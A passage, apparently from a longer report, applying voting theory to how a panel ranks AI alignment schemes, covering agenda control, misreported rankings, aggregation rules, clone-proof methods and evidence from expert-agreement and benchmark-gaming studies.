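Banks also proved that at least three options can win whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so voters' foresight weakens the chair's power without removing it. Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987), in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, found that other kinds of agenda, which Congress also uses, give the chair more influence, even over strategic voters.

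If the analyst first derives all the rankings from the causal diagrams and lets them decide each comparison, the votes are sincere and Miller's top cycle describes what the chair can achieve. Banks's result matters when people vote on each pair as it comes up, because they can vote strategically by anticipating later votes. To do this, they need to know the order in advance and how the others rank the schemes, so a chair who reveals one comparison at a time leaves them little choice but to vote sincerely.

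### McKelvey's theorem and a short list of schemes

In the best-known result on agenda control, the chair has far more power. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated options as points in a multidimensional space. For alignment schemes, two dimensions might be the amount of human oversight and the limits on what the agent may do. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. A chair can then lead the majority from almost any point to almost any other through a series of pairwise votes, unless some point is unbeaten, which is very unlikely. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences.

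Three voters whose ideal points form a triangle are enough to show how this works. If the chair reflects a proposal across the line joining two of these points, the new proposal is as far from each of those two points as the old one was. If the chair then moves it slightly closer to the line, both voters prefer it to the old one, so it wins by two to one. By repeating this with different sides, the chair can move the proposal far outside the triangle, to a point that all three voters like less than the starting point.

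*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions for this. The chair must know every voter's preferences, and the voters must vote sincerely and act on even the smallest differences between options. The chair must also be free to choose the order and to introduce as many options as necessary, however much they differ.

Most of these assumptions can hold in a comparison of schemes. Anyone who has the profile can predict every vote, the diagrams' rankings are sincere, and a ranking records small and large differences in the same way. The chair can choose the order unless the panel has fixed it. But on a short, fixed list the chair cannot introduce the intermediate options that McKelvey's theorem relies on, so only schemes in the list's top cycle can win. The comparison comes closer to McKelvey's case if the panel lets proponents keep submitting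 new versions of their schemes, with a little more oversight or slightly looser limits.

Even with unlimited options, the chair's power has practical limits. Feld and colleagues measure disagreement by the "yolk", which in two dimensions is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If the yolk is small, moving the result away from the centre takes either a long series of votes or proposals that swing wildly back and forth.

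### A chair who does not know the votes

P's proponent may not know how the votes will go, especially if the panel works out each comparison only when it comes up. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) shows that this ignorance disadvantages the chair surprisingly little.

In their model, a committee has to rank all the options, and the chair chooses which pair to put to a vote next. The committee ranks the winner of each vote above the loser. If it has placed x above y and y above z, it immediately places x above z without a vote. The chair has a personal ranking and wants the committee's to match it. One committee ranking is clearly better for the chair than another if it agrees with the chair's ranking on every pair where the other does, and on at least one more.

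A chair who knew all the votes could always avoid a result when a clearly better one was available. Curello and Sinander prove that a chair who knows none of them can do the same by using insertion sort, a standard sorting method. The chair first holds a vote between their two least-favoured options. The next option up in the chair's ranking then faces the top of the list so far, then the second, and so on until it wins a vote or reaches the bottom. The chair repeats this with each remaining option, ending with the favourite.

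Suppose P's proponent is the chair and prefers P to Q and Q to R. The process takes two votes:

1. Q faces R. R wins, so the list is R, Q.
2. P faces R, which is at the top. P wins by four to one, so the committee places P above R and therefore above Q as well.

The final ranking is P, R, Q. The chair has placed P above Q without a vote between them, although Q would have beaten P. If Q had won the first vote, it would have been at the top, so the chair would have put P against Q next. The chair only needs to see each result before choosing the next pair.

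If the chair had instead put P against Q after R beat Q, Q would have won. P would then have ranked below R, because R was already above Q. The final ranking would have been R, Q, P, the reverse of what the chair wanted, even though P beats R easily. Curello and Sinander call this mistake taking a risk. The other mistake, missing an opportunity, is calling a vote on a pair that other votes might have decided in the chair's favor without a direct vote. Starting with P against R would be an example, because P would have ranked above R automatically if P had beaten Q and Q had beaten R. They prove that a strategy always avoids clearly worse results if and only if it never makes either mistake.

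However, a chair who cares only about first place may still gain from knowing the votes. In one of Curello and Sinander's examples, with four options, the chair's favourite can finish first, but only if the second favourite finishes last. Insertion sort puts the second favourite first and the favourite second. Neither result is clearly better by their definition, but a proponent who only wants to win would choose the one that puts the favourite first. With three schemes, knowing the votes gives no such advantage, because keeping P out of the first vote puts it first whenever any order can.

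The model assumes that the result of a vote on two options doesn't depend on earlier votes. A written profile guarantees this, but people who judge the pairs one after another may be influenced by their previous judgments. Curello and Sinander point out that the model also fits an adviser who asks one leader with inconsistent preferences to make a series of comparisons. A funder who relies on a single analyst could be in this position.

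### Evidence from a flying club and from elections

Plott and Levine (1978), who wrote *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and could shape the agenda, which gave them a practical reason to study its influence. After studying the question further in laboratory experiments, they concluded that controlling the agenda alone can control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they did not yet know how wide that range was.

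The club resembles a panel that debates a long list of schemes at a meeting, where nobody can check every pair. With only three schemes and five written rankings, however, anyone can check all the pairs in a few minutes and see the cycle.

Cycles also seem to be uncommon in real votes. Bredereck and colleagues analysed 135 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. For each set, they calculated the share of options, other than the original winner, that could win under some order of the amendment procedure. The average was zero for sets with three or four options and 3.5% for those with more. These are geometric means, which low values pull down sharply, so the order may still have mattered a great deal in a few sets.

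Nobody knows whether causal diagrams produce cycles more often than voters do. If each of five diagrams were equally likely to rank three schemes in any of the six possible orders, 540 of the 7,776 possible combinations of rankings, or about 7%, would contain a cycle. A proponent who can add schemes to the list could deliberately choose one that creates a cycle.

### When the order makes no difference

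If a Condorcet winner exists and the votes are sincere, it wins under the amendment procedure whatever the order. It beats whichever scheme has survived when it enters, and then every scheme that follows. For example, when P, D and Q are the only schemes, Q beats both of the others, so P's proponent gains nothing by changing the order.

Some procedures that take schemes in turn lack this protection. One is the successive procedure, which many European parliaments use, including those of France and Germany. They consider one option at a time and accept it if a majority prefers it to all the options that remain. Otherwise they reject it and move on to the next.

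Suppose d1 and d2 ranked Q second and R third, with the other diagrams unchanged. Q would then beat P by three to two and R by four to one, so it would win under every order of the amendment procedure. But if the panel used the successive procedure and considered Q first, only d4 and d5 would rank it above both rivals, so the panel would reject it. P would then beat R by four to one and win. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) notes that any option a chair can make win under the amendment procedure can also win under some order of the successive procedure.

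## Misreporting how a diagram ranks the schemes

All the moves described so far can work even if everyone reports the diagrams' rankings truthfully. But a diagram's reader, the person who derives a ranking from it, can also report a false ranking.

Suppose the panel compares P and Q with a third scheme, E, which ranks last under all five diagrams. If every reader reports honestly, Q wins the Borda count with 8 points to P's 7. The readers of d1 and d2 want P to win. They can't raise P's score, because their diagrams already rank it first, but they can lower Q's score by reporting that their diagrams rank E above Q.

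| Reports | P | Q | E | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 7 | 8 | 0 | Q |
| d1 reported as P, E, Q | 7 | 7 | 1 | Tie |
| d1 and d2 reported as P, E, Q | 7 | 6 | 2 | P |
| The same, with d3, d4 and d5 reported as Q, E, P | 4 | 6 | 5 | Q |

In the last row, the other three readers retaliate by ranking E above P. Q wins again, but E now finishes ahead of P and only one point behind Q, although every diagram ranks E last.

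The reports that make P win match the true rankings in the earlier decoy example, with E in place of D, so someone who sees only the reports can't tell whether the proponent added a decoy or the readers lied. The lie also leaves a false record that E is safer than Q under two hypotheses, and people may rely on it later.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that changing the rule cannot entirely remove the temptation to lie. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973), strategic voting means getting a preferred result by misrepresenting one's preferences. Write R_i for reader i's true ranking, R_{−i} for the other readers' reports and f for the rule. Reader i can manipulate the rule if, for some false ranking R′_i,

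$$f(R'_i, R_{-i}) \succ_{R_i} f(R_i, R_{-i}),$$

which means that i truly prefers the winner that the lie produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem as a conflict between five conditions, which no rule can meet together:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- Range: at least three schemes can win, each under some combination of rankings.
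- Resoluteness: the rule always picks exactly one winner.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no reader who always gets their favourite among the schemes that can win.
- Strategy-proofness: no reader can ever manipulate the rule.

With three or more schemes and a fixed way of breaking ties, the Borda count meets the first four conditions, so it must fail the last. In the example, one false report produces a tie, so P wins if the tie-break favours P. If the tie-break favours Q, two readers must misreport, but one would be enough if d1 truly ranked E second. P and Q would then tie on true reports, and Q would win the tie-break. The reader of d2 could make P win instead by falsely reporting that d2 also ranks E second.

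This theorem, like the earlier one on candidates who withdraw, doesn't show that such cases are common. In the original example, the readers of d1 and d2 could not make P win under plurality or pairwise majority, because three of the five diagrams rank Q first.

### Why the theorem holds

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof that if a rule is strategy-proof and there are at least three schemes, each of which can win, then one reader must be a dictator. A group of readers is decisive if any scheme they all rank first wins, whatever the other readers report.

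1. The group of all readers is decisive. Start with any reports under which x wins, and let the readers switch, one at a time, to rankings with x first. If a switch made x lose, a reader who truly held the new ranking could gain by reporting the old one. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so x keeps winning.
2. If every reader ranks either x or y first, x or y wins. Suppose all readers have x and y in their top two places but z wins. Let those who rank x first swap x and y, one at a time. Neither x nor y can start to win, because the reader who caused the change would have gained by lying. But once everyone ranks y first, y must win, which is a contradiction. Ninjbat extends this to readers who rank x or y first and the other one anywhere.
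3. If x wins when a group ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last, the group is decisive. The outsiders can't make x lose by changing their reports, or they would gain by doing so. The members can't make it lose while they keep it first, for the reason given in step 1. So x wins whenever the group ranks it first. Now let the group rank x first and y second, while the outsiders rank z first and y last. Again x wins. If the members swap x and y one at a time, the winner must still be x or y, or a member could gain by reporting the old ranking. But all first places now belong to y or z, so by step 2 the winner is y or z. It must therefore be y, and the same argument shows that y wins whenever the group ranks it first.
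4. Any decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group. Let one member rank x first and y last, and let the other members do the opposite. Readers outside the group also rank x first and y last. By step 2, x or y wins. If y wins, the other members are decisive by step 3. If x wins, Ninjbat shows by more changes of the same kind that the one member is decisive alone.

Repeating step 4 eventually leaves a decisive group of one reader, who is a dictator. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two schemes because step 3 needs a third, z.

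### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem addresses only whether a person can benefit from reporting a false ranking when the diagrams and schemes are fixed. By itself, it does not show that a proponent can always win by choosing which diagrams to count or which schemes to compare. Analyzing those choices requires separate results, such as Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton's theorem on candidates who withdraw.

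A strategy-proof rule also doesn't protect against the other moves. Majority rule is strategy-proof when only P and Q are on the list, but P's proponent can still win by adding d6 and d7.

The theorem also assumes that voters want their true rankings to prevail. This holds for readers of d1 who want P to win, but it fails if P's proponent reads d3, which truly ranks Q first. With only two schemes, that reader can report P above Q, and P wins by three diagrams to two. A strategy-proof rule doesn't prevent this, because it encourages people to report their own preferences, and here the reader's preference differs from the diagram's ranking. Who reads each diagram therefore matters under any rule.

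Some philosophers think strategic voting can be acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dowding and van Hees's distinction between sincere and insincere manipulation. In the 2000 US election, some Nader supporters voted for Gore as a compromise, which was sincere because they really did prefer him to Bush, the likely winner. Reporting E above Q is insincere because the reader knows that the diagram ranks Q above E. Even a sincere compromise would be out of place here, because a reader's job is to say what a diagram implies.

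### Ways around the theorem

Each way around the theorem requires dropping one of its conditions. The simplest is to compare only two schemes, P and Q, because readers who prefer P can then only hurt it by reporting that Q ranks first. But a panel with a longer list must first reduce it to two, which gives proponents another chance to steer the comparison.

A panel could also restrict the rankings to a single dimension. Suppose the schemes lie on a line from least to most human oversight. Rankings are single-peaked if each diagram ranks one scheme first and, on either side of it, ranks schemes lower the further away they are. The panel can then arrange the diagrams' first choices along the line and pick the middle one, which is strategy-proof for these rankings. With E on the list, the first choices are P, P, Q, Q and Q, so Q wins. Reporting E above Q no longer helps P, because the method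 uses only first choices.

Real rankings may not fit on a line. With three schemes, the middle one can never come last in a single-peaked ranking. But in the earlier example with scheme R, each of the three schemes came last under at least one diagram, so no line would fit them. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, point out that rejecting rankings that don't fit would just force voters to misreport them. (Single-peaked rankings also prevent majority cycles, which matters when choosing a rule.)

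The panel could also use chance. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof method of this kind is a lottery over rules under which either only one voter can affect the result or only two fixed options can win. For example, the panel could draw one diagram at random and adopt the scheme it ranks first, which would give P a 40% chance and Q a 60% chance. Or it could draw two of the three schemes at random and hold a majority vote between them, which would give P a one-third chance and Q two-thirds.

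Gibbard called these methods unattractive. Drawing one diagram at random ignores the other four. Drawing two schemes at random can select a winner even when every diagram ranks the same other scheme above it. If D were also on the list and the panel drew D and E, D would win although every diagram ranks P above it. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, the only strategy-proof methods that never select such a winner are lotteries over dictators, in which one randomly drawn ranking decides the outcome.

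The panel could instead allow ties and name a set of winners. Readers then need a way to compare sets. An optimist judges a set by its best member, and a pessimist by its worst. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a theorem about this case, and *Two statements of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem* (Ianovski, 2016) shows that its original form is equivalent to a simpler one by Alan Taylor. If there are at least three schemes, each can be the only winner under some profile, and neither an optimist nor a pessimist can ever gain by lying, then some reader is a weak dictator, whose first choice is always among the winners.

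One rule that meets these conditions selects every scheme that at least one diagram ranks first. Nobody can gain by lying, but in the example P and Q tie, so the panel must still choose between them. If the panel adds a tie-break, the whole procedure picks a single winner and, as Conitzer and Walsh note, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

Duggan and Schwartz's theorem doesn't cover a funder who always supports exactly two schemes, because no scheme can win alone. In *Manipulability of consular election rules*, Ianovski and Wilson (2016) proved that a strategy-proof rule for electing two winners has a dictator unless it amounts to two single-winner rules that never choose the same candidate.

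### Finding a false ranking that works

To lie effectively, readers need to know roughly what the others will report and work out which false ranking would help. Both can be difficult in a public election. On a panel, anyone with the diagrams can estimate the honest rankings, and working out which false ranking would help is usually easy.

Conitzer and Walsh describe a procedure that finds a successful lie for one voter under the Borda count whenever one exists. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each lower place with any option that still lets the favourite win. If the reader of d1 has already reported P, E, Q, the reader of d2 puts P first and E second, because putting Q second would leave a tie.

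For two voters working together, the problem becomes computationally hard in the worst case as the list of options grows. This difficulty offers no protection on a short list, because three schemes have only six possible rankings without ties, and two readers can check all 36 combinations of reports.

### How someone might notice a false report

Anyone with the diagram can check a claim about its paths. Suppose that under d1, Q leaves a possible incentive to flatter raters, while E leaves that incentive and another to corrupt the training data. If d1's reader ranks the schemes by their number of possible incentives, fewest first, and puts E above Q, a second person can quickly find the error.

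Suppose instead that Q leaves only the incentive to flatter raters and E leaves only the incentive to corrupt data. The ranking now depends on which incentive is worse, and the diagram can't show that. A dishonest reader can say that flattery is worse, and nobody can refute this by checking the arrows. Lies about how bad each incentive is are therefore the most likely to go undetected.

A statistical test might help if there were enough data. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020) proposes one for peer assessment, where people rank one another's work. It checks whether reviewers' rankings improve the final positions of their own entries more than chance would explain. An honest ranking may also happen to help the reviewer, so the test can use an impartial person's rankings of the same work as well. A comparison with five diagrams provides little data for such a test, since someone who ranked three schemes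 at random would report P, E, Q one time in six.

The panel could ask a second, impartial reader to rank the schemes under the same diagram. This check reveals more if honest readers usually agree.

### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE*, a study that Anthropic published in August, provides evidence on a similar task. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals. They aimed to build a benchmark for testing whether AI models can make the same judgments.

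Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers independently scored each set of three, giving every proposal a score from 1 to 5 and stating their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences between proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of that researcher's discussion. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

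| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The study's main result is that agreement among experts rose from 53% to 68%, but this rise reflects both discussion and a filter for strong confidence. Without the filter, agreement did not improve. The 68% is also based on only about 60 comparisons. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Experts agreed on an estimated 77% of these 92 pairs, even though they were the clearest cases.

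The researchers were not judging their own proposals, so they had no obvious reason to lie. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. The most common cause, at 23%, was differing expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but people may reasonably still disagree about facts that nobody can yet check or about how to weigh different goals.

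Ranking alignment schemes under a causal diagram is a different task. The diagram fixes some of the facts that the researchers disagreed about, which should make agreement easier, but the schemes may involve systems that nobody has built, which could make it harder. The sample was also small, and some researchers judged proposals outside their specialty. The exact percentages may not apply to these rankings, but they make it unsafe to assume that experts' judgments of severity will usually match.

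### Honest disagreement as cover

If honest readers often disagree, a contradiction from a second reader is weak evidence of a lie. Suppose a fraction q of readers are dishonest, and an honest reader agrees with the second reader with probability a. Suppose also that the second reader always contradicts a false report, which makes lies easier to catch than they really are. The probability that a contradicted report is dishonest is then

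$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-a)}.$$

If one reader in ten is dishonest, this gives:

| Agreement between honest readers | Probability that a contradicted report is dishonest |
|---|---|
| 53% | 19% |
| 68% | 26% |
| 77% | 33% |
| 98% | 85% |

The first three rows use agreement rates from TASTE. The last uses an assumed rate for claims about paths, on which two careful people should almost always agree. A contradiction about a path would justify serious suspicion, but one about severity would usually come from an honest reader.

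Asking readers how confident they are would not solve the problem. Among the researchers in TASTE, strong confidence after discussion was associated with higher agreement, but a dishonest reader can claim to be confident. If the panel gave confident reports more weight, it would reward that claim.

AI models are not yet clearly able to give impartial second readings either. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the benchmark, and the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most of the others did no better than chance. Some also changed their answers considerably when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

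With more judgments, the direction of a reader's disagreements might reveal a bias. Suppose a reader disagrees with impartial colleagues ten times. If each disagreement is equally likely to help or hurt P, the chance that all ten help P is about one in 1,000. But a reader who honestly expects P's main technique to work well would show the same pattern. Hiding the schemes' names might not remove this bias, because an expert may recognise the technique from its description.

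## Choosing the aggregation rule

Honest reports can still leave the verdict open. In the earlier example with scheme R, d1 and d2 rank the schemes P, R, Q; d3 ranks them R, Q, P; and d4 and d5 rank them Q, P, R. These rankings form a majority cycle, so the winner depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives a point for each rival ranked lower | P wins with 6 points to Q's 5 and R's 4 |
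| Single transferable vote (STV) | Drops the scheme with the fewest first places, passes its votes to the next choice, and repeats | R drops out, then Q beats P by 3 to 2 |
| Plurality | Counts first places | P and Q tie with 2 each |
| Copeland's rule | Gives a point for each rival beaten by pairwise majority | All three tie with 1 each |

P's proponent can recommend the Borda count because it uses the whole of each ranking, while Q's supporters can recommend STV because it stops near copies of a scheme from splitting its vote. Both reasons are true, and neither side has to dispute any of the rankings.

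Gans (2026) analyses this kind of influence in *Bayesian Non-Persuasion*. Rules against manipulation usually protect the information behind a decision. An institution can obey them and still steer the outcome by choosing among authorised procedures that turn the same belief into different actions. In Gans's main example, a judge chooses between permissible ways of stating the law to a jury. The choice can affect the verdict even if no juror's view of the facts changes.

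Gans finds that this gap in the rules is widest near a decision threshold, where a small change in beliefs would change the decision anyway but the procedures can still disagree just as much. The example above is close to such a threshold. If d2 ranked the schemes Q, P, R instead, Q would win under all four rules.

Published leaderboards show the same effect. In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) re-ranked the systems on two language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, under five voting rules. On SuperGLUE, three of the five rules, including plurality and Copeland's, put a different system first than the mean score did. On GLUE the leader stayed the same, but the human baseline rose by up to 13 places.

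### Adding and deleting schemes or diagrams

One way to choose a rule is to ask which attacks it withstands. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied how hard it is to make a chosen candidate win by changing who stands or who votes. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, added the opposite aim, stopping a candidate from winning, and a further rule, approval voting. For each attack, a rule falls into one of three classes:

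- Immune: the attack can never achieve its aim.
- Vulnerable: the attack sometimes works, and a computer can always find out quickly whether it will.
- Resistant: the attack sometimes works, but finding out whether it will is NP-complete. Most computer scientists expect that no method can solve such problems quickly in every large case.

Condorcet voting elects the Condorcet winner, or nothing if there is none. In approval voting, each diagram marks every scheme as acceptable or not, and the scheme with the most approvals wins. With schemes as candidates and diagrams as voters, the results are:

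| Attack | Aim | Plurality | Condorcet | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add schemes | Make one win | Resistant | Immune | Immune |
| Add schemes | Stop one | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Delete schemes | Make one win | Resistant | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Delete schemes | Stop one | Resistant | Immune | Immune |
| Add diagrams | Make one win | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
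| Add diagrams | Stop one | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Delete diagrams | Make one win | Vulnerable | Resistant | Resistant |
| Delete diagrams | Stop one | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

Winning here means winning outright, so a tie is enough to stop a scheme.

Suppose Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. Under Condorcet voting, P's proponent cannot make P win by adding schemes, because P would still lose to Q, but adding R would stop Q from winning. Deleting schemes can make P win. If the list is P, Q and R, removing Q leaves only R, which P beats. But if Q already beats every rival, removing some of those rivals cannot stop it from winning.

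Approval voting behaves the same way only if the standard for approval is absolute, such as "leaves no incentive to tamper with the reward", because a scheme's approvals then do not depend on the rest of the list. A new scheme can overtake Q but cannot add to P's total. If the standard is instead to rank in the safer half of the list under each diagram, adding a weak scheme can push P into that half.

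Plurality results can be steered toward either aim. Adding Q2 and Q3 to the list earlier split Q's first places and made P win. Deleting them would make Q win again.

Changing the set of diagrams can change the result under all three rules. Under plurality, P's proponent can add diagrams that rank P first. Under Condorcet voting with many schemes, it is harder to choose diagrams that make P win, because a diagram that helps P against Q may hurt it against R. Stopping Q is easier, because only one rival has to catch up with Q, and the proponent can check the rivals one at a time. The same is true under approval voting.

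### Why resistance offers little protection

The interest in resistance goes back to an idea from around 1990 that a rule might make control too hard to plan, even if no rule can make it impossible. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a committee chair who could rig a vote but would need a million years of computing to work out how. The paper proves that Copeland's rule resists every standard way of making a candidate win. Copeland's was the first natural rule with an easily computed winner to do so.

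But NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases of a problem get as it grows, and a comparison of schemes is small. Hubinger's list left out 15 possible pairings of a training method with a checking method. A proponent who could add any of these could choose among 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets, and a laptop could test them all in seconds. Plurality is resistant to added schemes, yet finding Q2 and Q3 didn't require a computer.

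Several theorems support this point for rules that look well protected. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012), in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control*, studied two rules that are resistant to many attacks. They found algorithms whose running time is at most

$$f(j)\cdot I^{c},$$

where j is the number of candidates, I is the size of the input and c is a constant that does not depend on j. The function f may grow very fast, but with few candidates it stays manageable. They call the rules' resistance "quite fragile". *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (2010) reaches a similar result for many other rules, even when the attacker combines bribery with adding and deleting both candidates and voters.

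A panel may instead have few diagrams and a long list of schemes. Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, compare this to a hiring committee, where a handful of people who know one another's views well consider hundreds of applicants. For every rule they studied, an attacker can efficiently work out how to stop a candidate from winning by adding or deleting others. Making a candidate win can still be hard, since the problem is NP-hard under the Borda count with as few as ten voters, and under Copeland's rule with 20 voters for adding candidates and 26 for deleting them. These hardness results require many candidates, so they offer some protection to a panel with ten diagrams and hundreds of variants, but almost none to one with a short list.

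For most panels, the useful entries in the table are the "immune" ones, which hold for comparisons of any size. These panels should treat both "resistant" and "vulnerable" as signs that the attack can work.

### How many rankings someone has to alter

Gordienko and colleagues measured a different attack, in which a developer trains a model on some of a benchmark's tasks. The model rises in those tasks' rankings, and the other models keep their order relative to one another. The equivalent in an election is shift bribery, in which an outsider pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings. Training corresponds to the version with all-or-nothing prices, in which each voter charges a fixed amount however far the candidate moves.

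For each model on two benchmarks, they calculated the fewest tasks the developer would have to train on for the model to reach first place. The data covered 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The calculation assumes that training produces a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else. This assumption favours the developer, since real training on leaked data may fall short of a perfect score and may harm performance on other tasks.

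| Rule | MMLU, median number of subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, median number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Mean win rate, the benchmark counterpart of the Borda count, required the most training on both benchmarks. Finding the set of tasks that requires the least training is NP-hard under this rule, but integer-programming software found exact answers even with 4,507 models.

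Under the mean, the developer can concentrate on the tasks where the model has the most to gain. Write m for the number of tasks, Δ for the leader's advantage in mean score, and G₍ᵢ₎ for the model's i-th largest possible gain. The developer needs the smallest k for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)} \ge m\Delta.$$

A model that trails by an average of 0.1 points across 57 subjects is 5.7 points behind in total. If it can gain half a point per subject, improving on 12 subjects is enough to close the gap.

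Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first in half of the tasks at least ties with every rival, so half is always enough. The medians of 29 and 12 equal that limit, so a typical model needs the maximum number of tasks.

The Borda count requires more because low ranks on the remaining tasks still count. Suppose there are m diagrams and n schemes, and every diagram ranks one scheme first and another last. Moving the last scheme to the top of k diagrams gives it k(n − 1) points and costs the leader one point each time. It catches up only if

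$$k(n-1) \ge m(n-1) - k, \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge \frac{m(n-1)}{n}.$$

With five diagrams and ten schemes, someone would have to alter all five rankings. Under pairwise majority, three would be enough.

The medians describe typical models, but gaming matters most for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.33% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks under pairwise majority, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and about 1% under the mean and the median. The uncertainty ranges for pairwise majority and mean win rate overlap, so the data don't show which is safer against strong contenders. On MMLU, only one of the 22 models could do so under either rule, and it must be the model already in first place, which needs no extra training.

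In a comparison of schemes, training on a task corresponds to altering a diagram's ranking, by redrawing the diagram or misreporting what it implies. These figures do not measure the effect of adding a diagram, which is a different attack. In the running example with only P and Q, the proponent can make P win by altering one ranking, but would have to add two diagrams to get the same result.

The comparison with misreporting is also incomplete because training can only raise the developer's own model in the rankings, while a dishonest reader can lower a rival, as the readers of d1 and d2 did when they ranked E above Q. That lie worked under the Borda count and would have failed under pairwise majority. Gordienko and colleagues' figures therefore probably overstate how well the Borda count would protect a panel from misreporting by its own readers.

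### The cost of using the whole ranking

The Borda count is hard to manipulate through the tasks because it takes every rival into account, but for the same reason its result depends on which rivals are included. By the formula above, altering rankings has less effect when the list of schemes is longer, though each added scheme could be a decoy. HELM switched to mean scores partly because of this dependence on the list.

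Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system to a ranking changes the order of those already in it. They started with two random systems from GLUE and added the others one at a time until all 30 were included. Over 50 runs, the existing order changed an average of about eight times per run under the Borda count, five under plurality and three under Copeland's rule. It never changed under mean scores, but a panel that has only rankings cannot use them.

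The better rule depends on which choices a proponent can influence. The Borda count makes most sense when people with no stake in the result have set the list of schemes and the main worry is that someone will redraw diagrams to raise a favourite's ranking. If proponents can submit variants, pairwise majority is safer, as long as the panel has a plan for handling cycles.

### Rules that ignore clones

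Some rules deal with both cycles and near copies. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether its group wins, or whether any scheme outside the group wins. Of the well-known rules Nicolaus Tideman tested, only STV met this standard. But STV can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, and raising a scheme in some rankings can make it lose. Tideman therefore proposed another rule, ranked pairs, and later work showed that Markus Schulze's rule is also independent of clones.

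Ranked pairs starts with the largest pairwise majority and works down to the smallest. It accepts each result unless it contradicts those already accepted, and the scheme at the top of the final order wins.

Schulze's rule compares chains of victories. Let m(a, b) be the number of diagrams that rank a above b minus the number that rank b above a. A chain is as strong as its weakest link, so the strength of x's best chain to y is

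$$p(x,y) = \max_{\text{chains from } x \text{ to } y}\ \min_{\text{links } (a,b)} m(a,b).$$

A scheme wins if its best chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's best chain back. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) shows that this rule elects any Condorcet winner, that moving a scheme up in a ranking never hurts it, and that schemes outside the top cycle don't affect the result.

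Both rules defeat the earlier moves with clones. Q wins when the decoy D joins the list, and a version of Q wins when Q2 and Q3 do. Neither rule, however, satisfies Arrow's independence condition, so a proponent can still use schemes that are not clones. Let S and T be two such schemes:

| Diagrams | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, d2 | P | S | T | Q |
| d3 | S | T | Q | P |
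| d4 | T | Q | P | S |
| d5 | Q | P | S | T |

Q still beats P by three diagrams to two, but P beats S, S beats T and T beats Q, each by four to one. Ranked pairs accepts those three results first and then discards Q's victory over P, so P wins and Q comes last. Schulze's rule also elects P, because P's chain to Q has a strength of 3 and Q's direct victory over P has a strength of 1. Finding S and T would be harder for a proponent than removing a safeguard from P, because the two schemes need quite particular strengths and weaknesses. Under Condorcet voting, S and T would prevent Q from winning but could not make P win.

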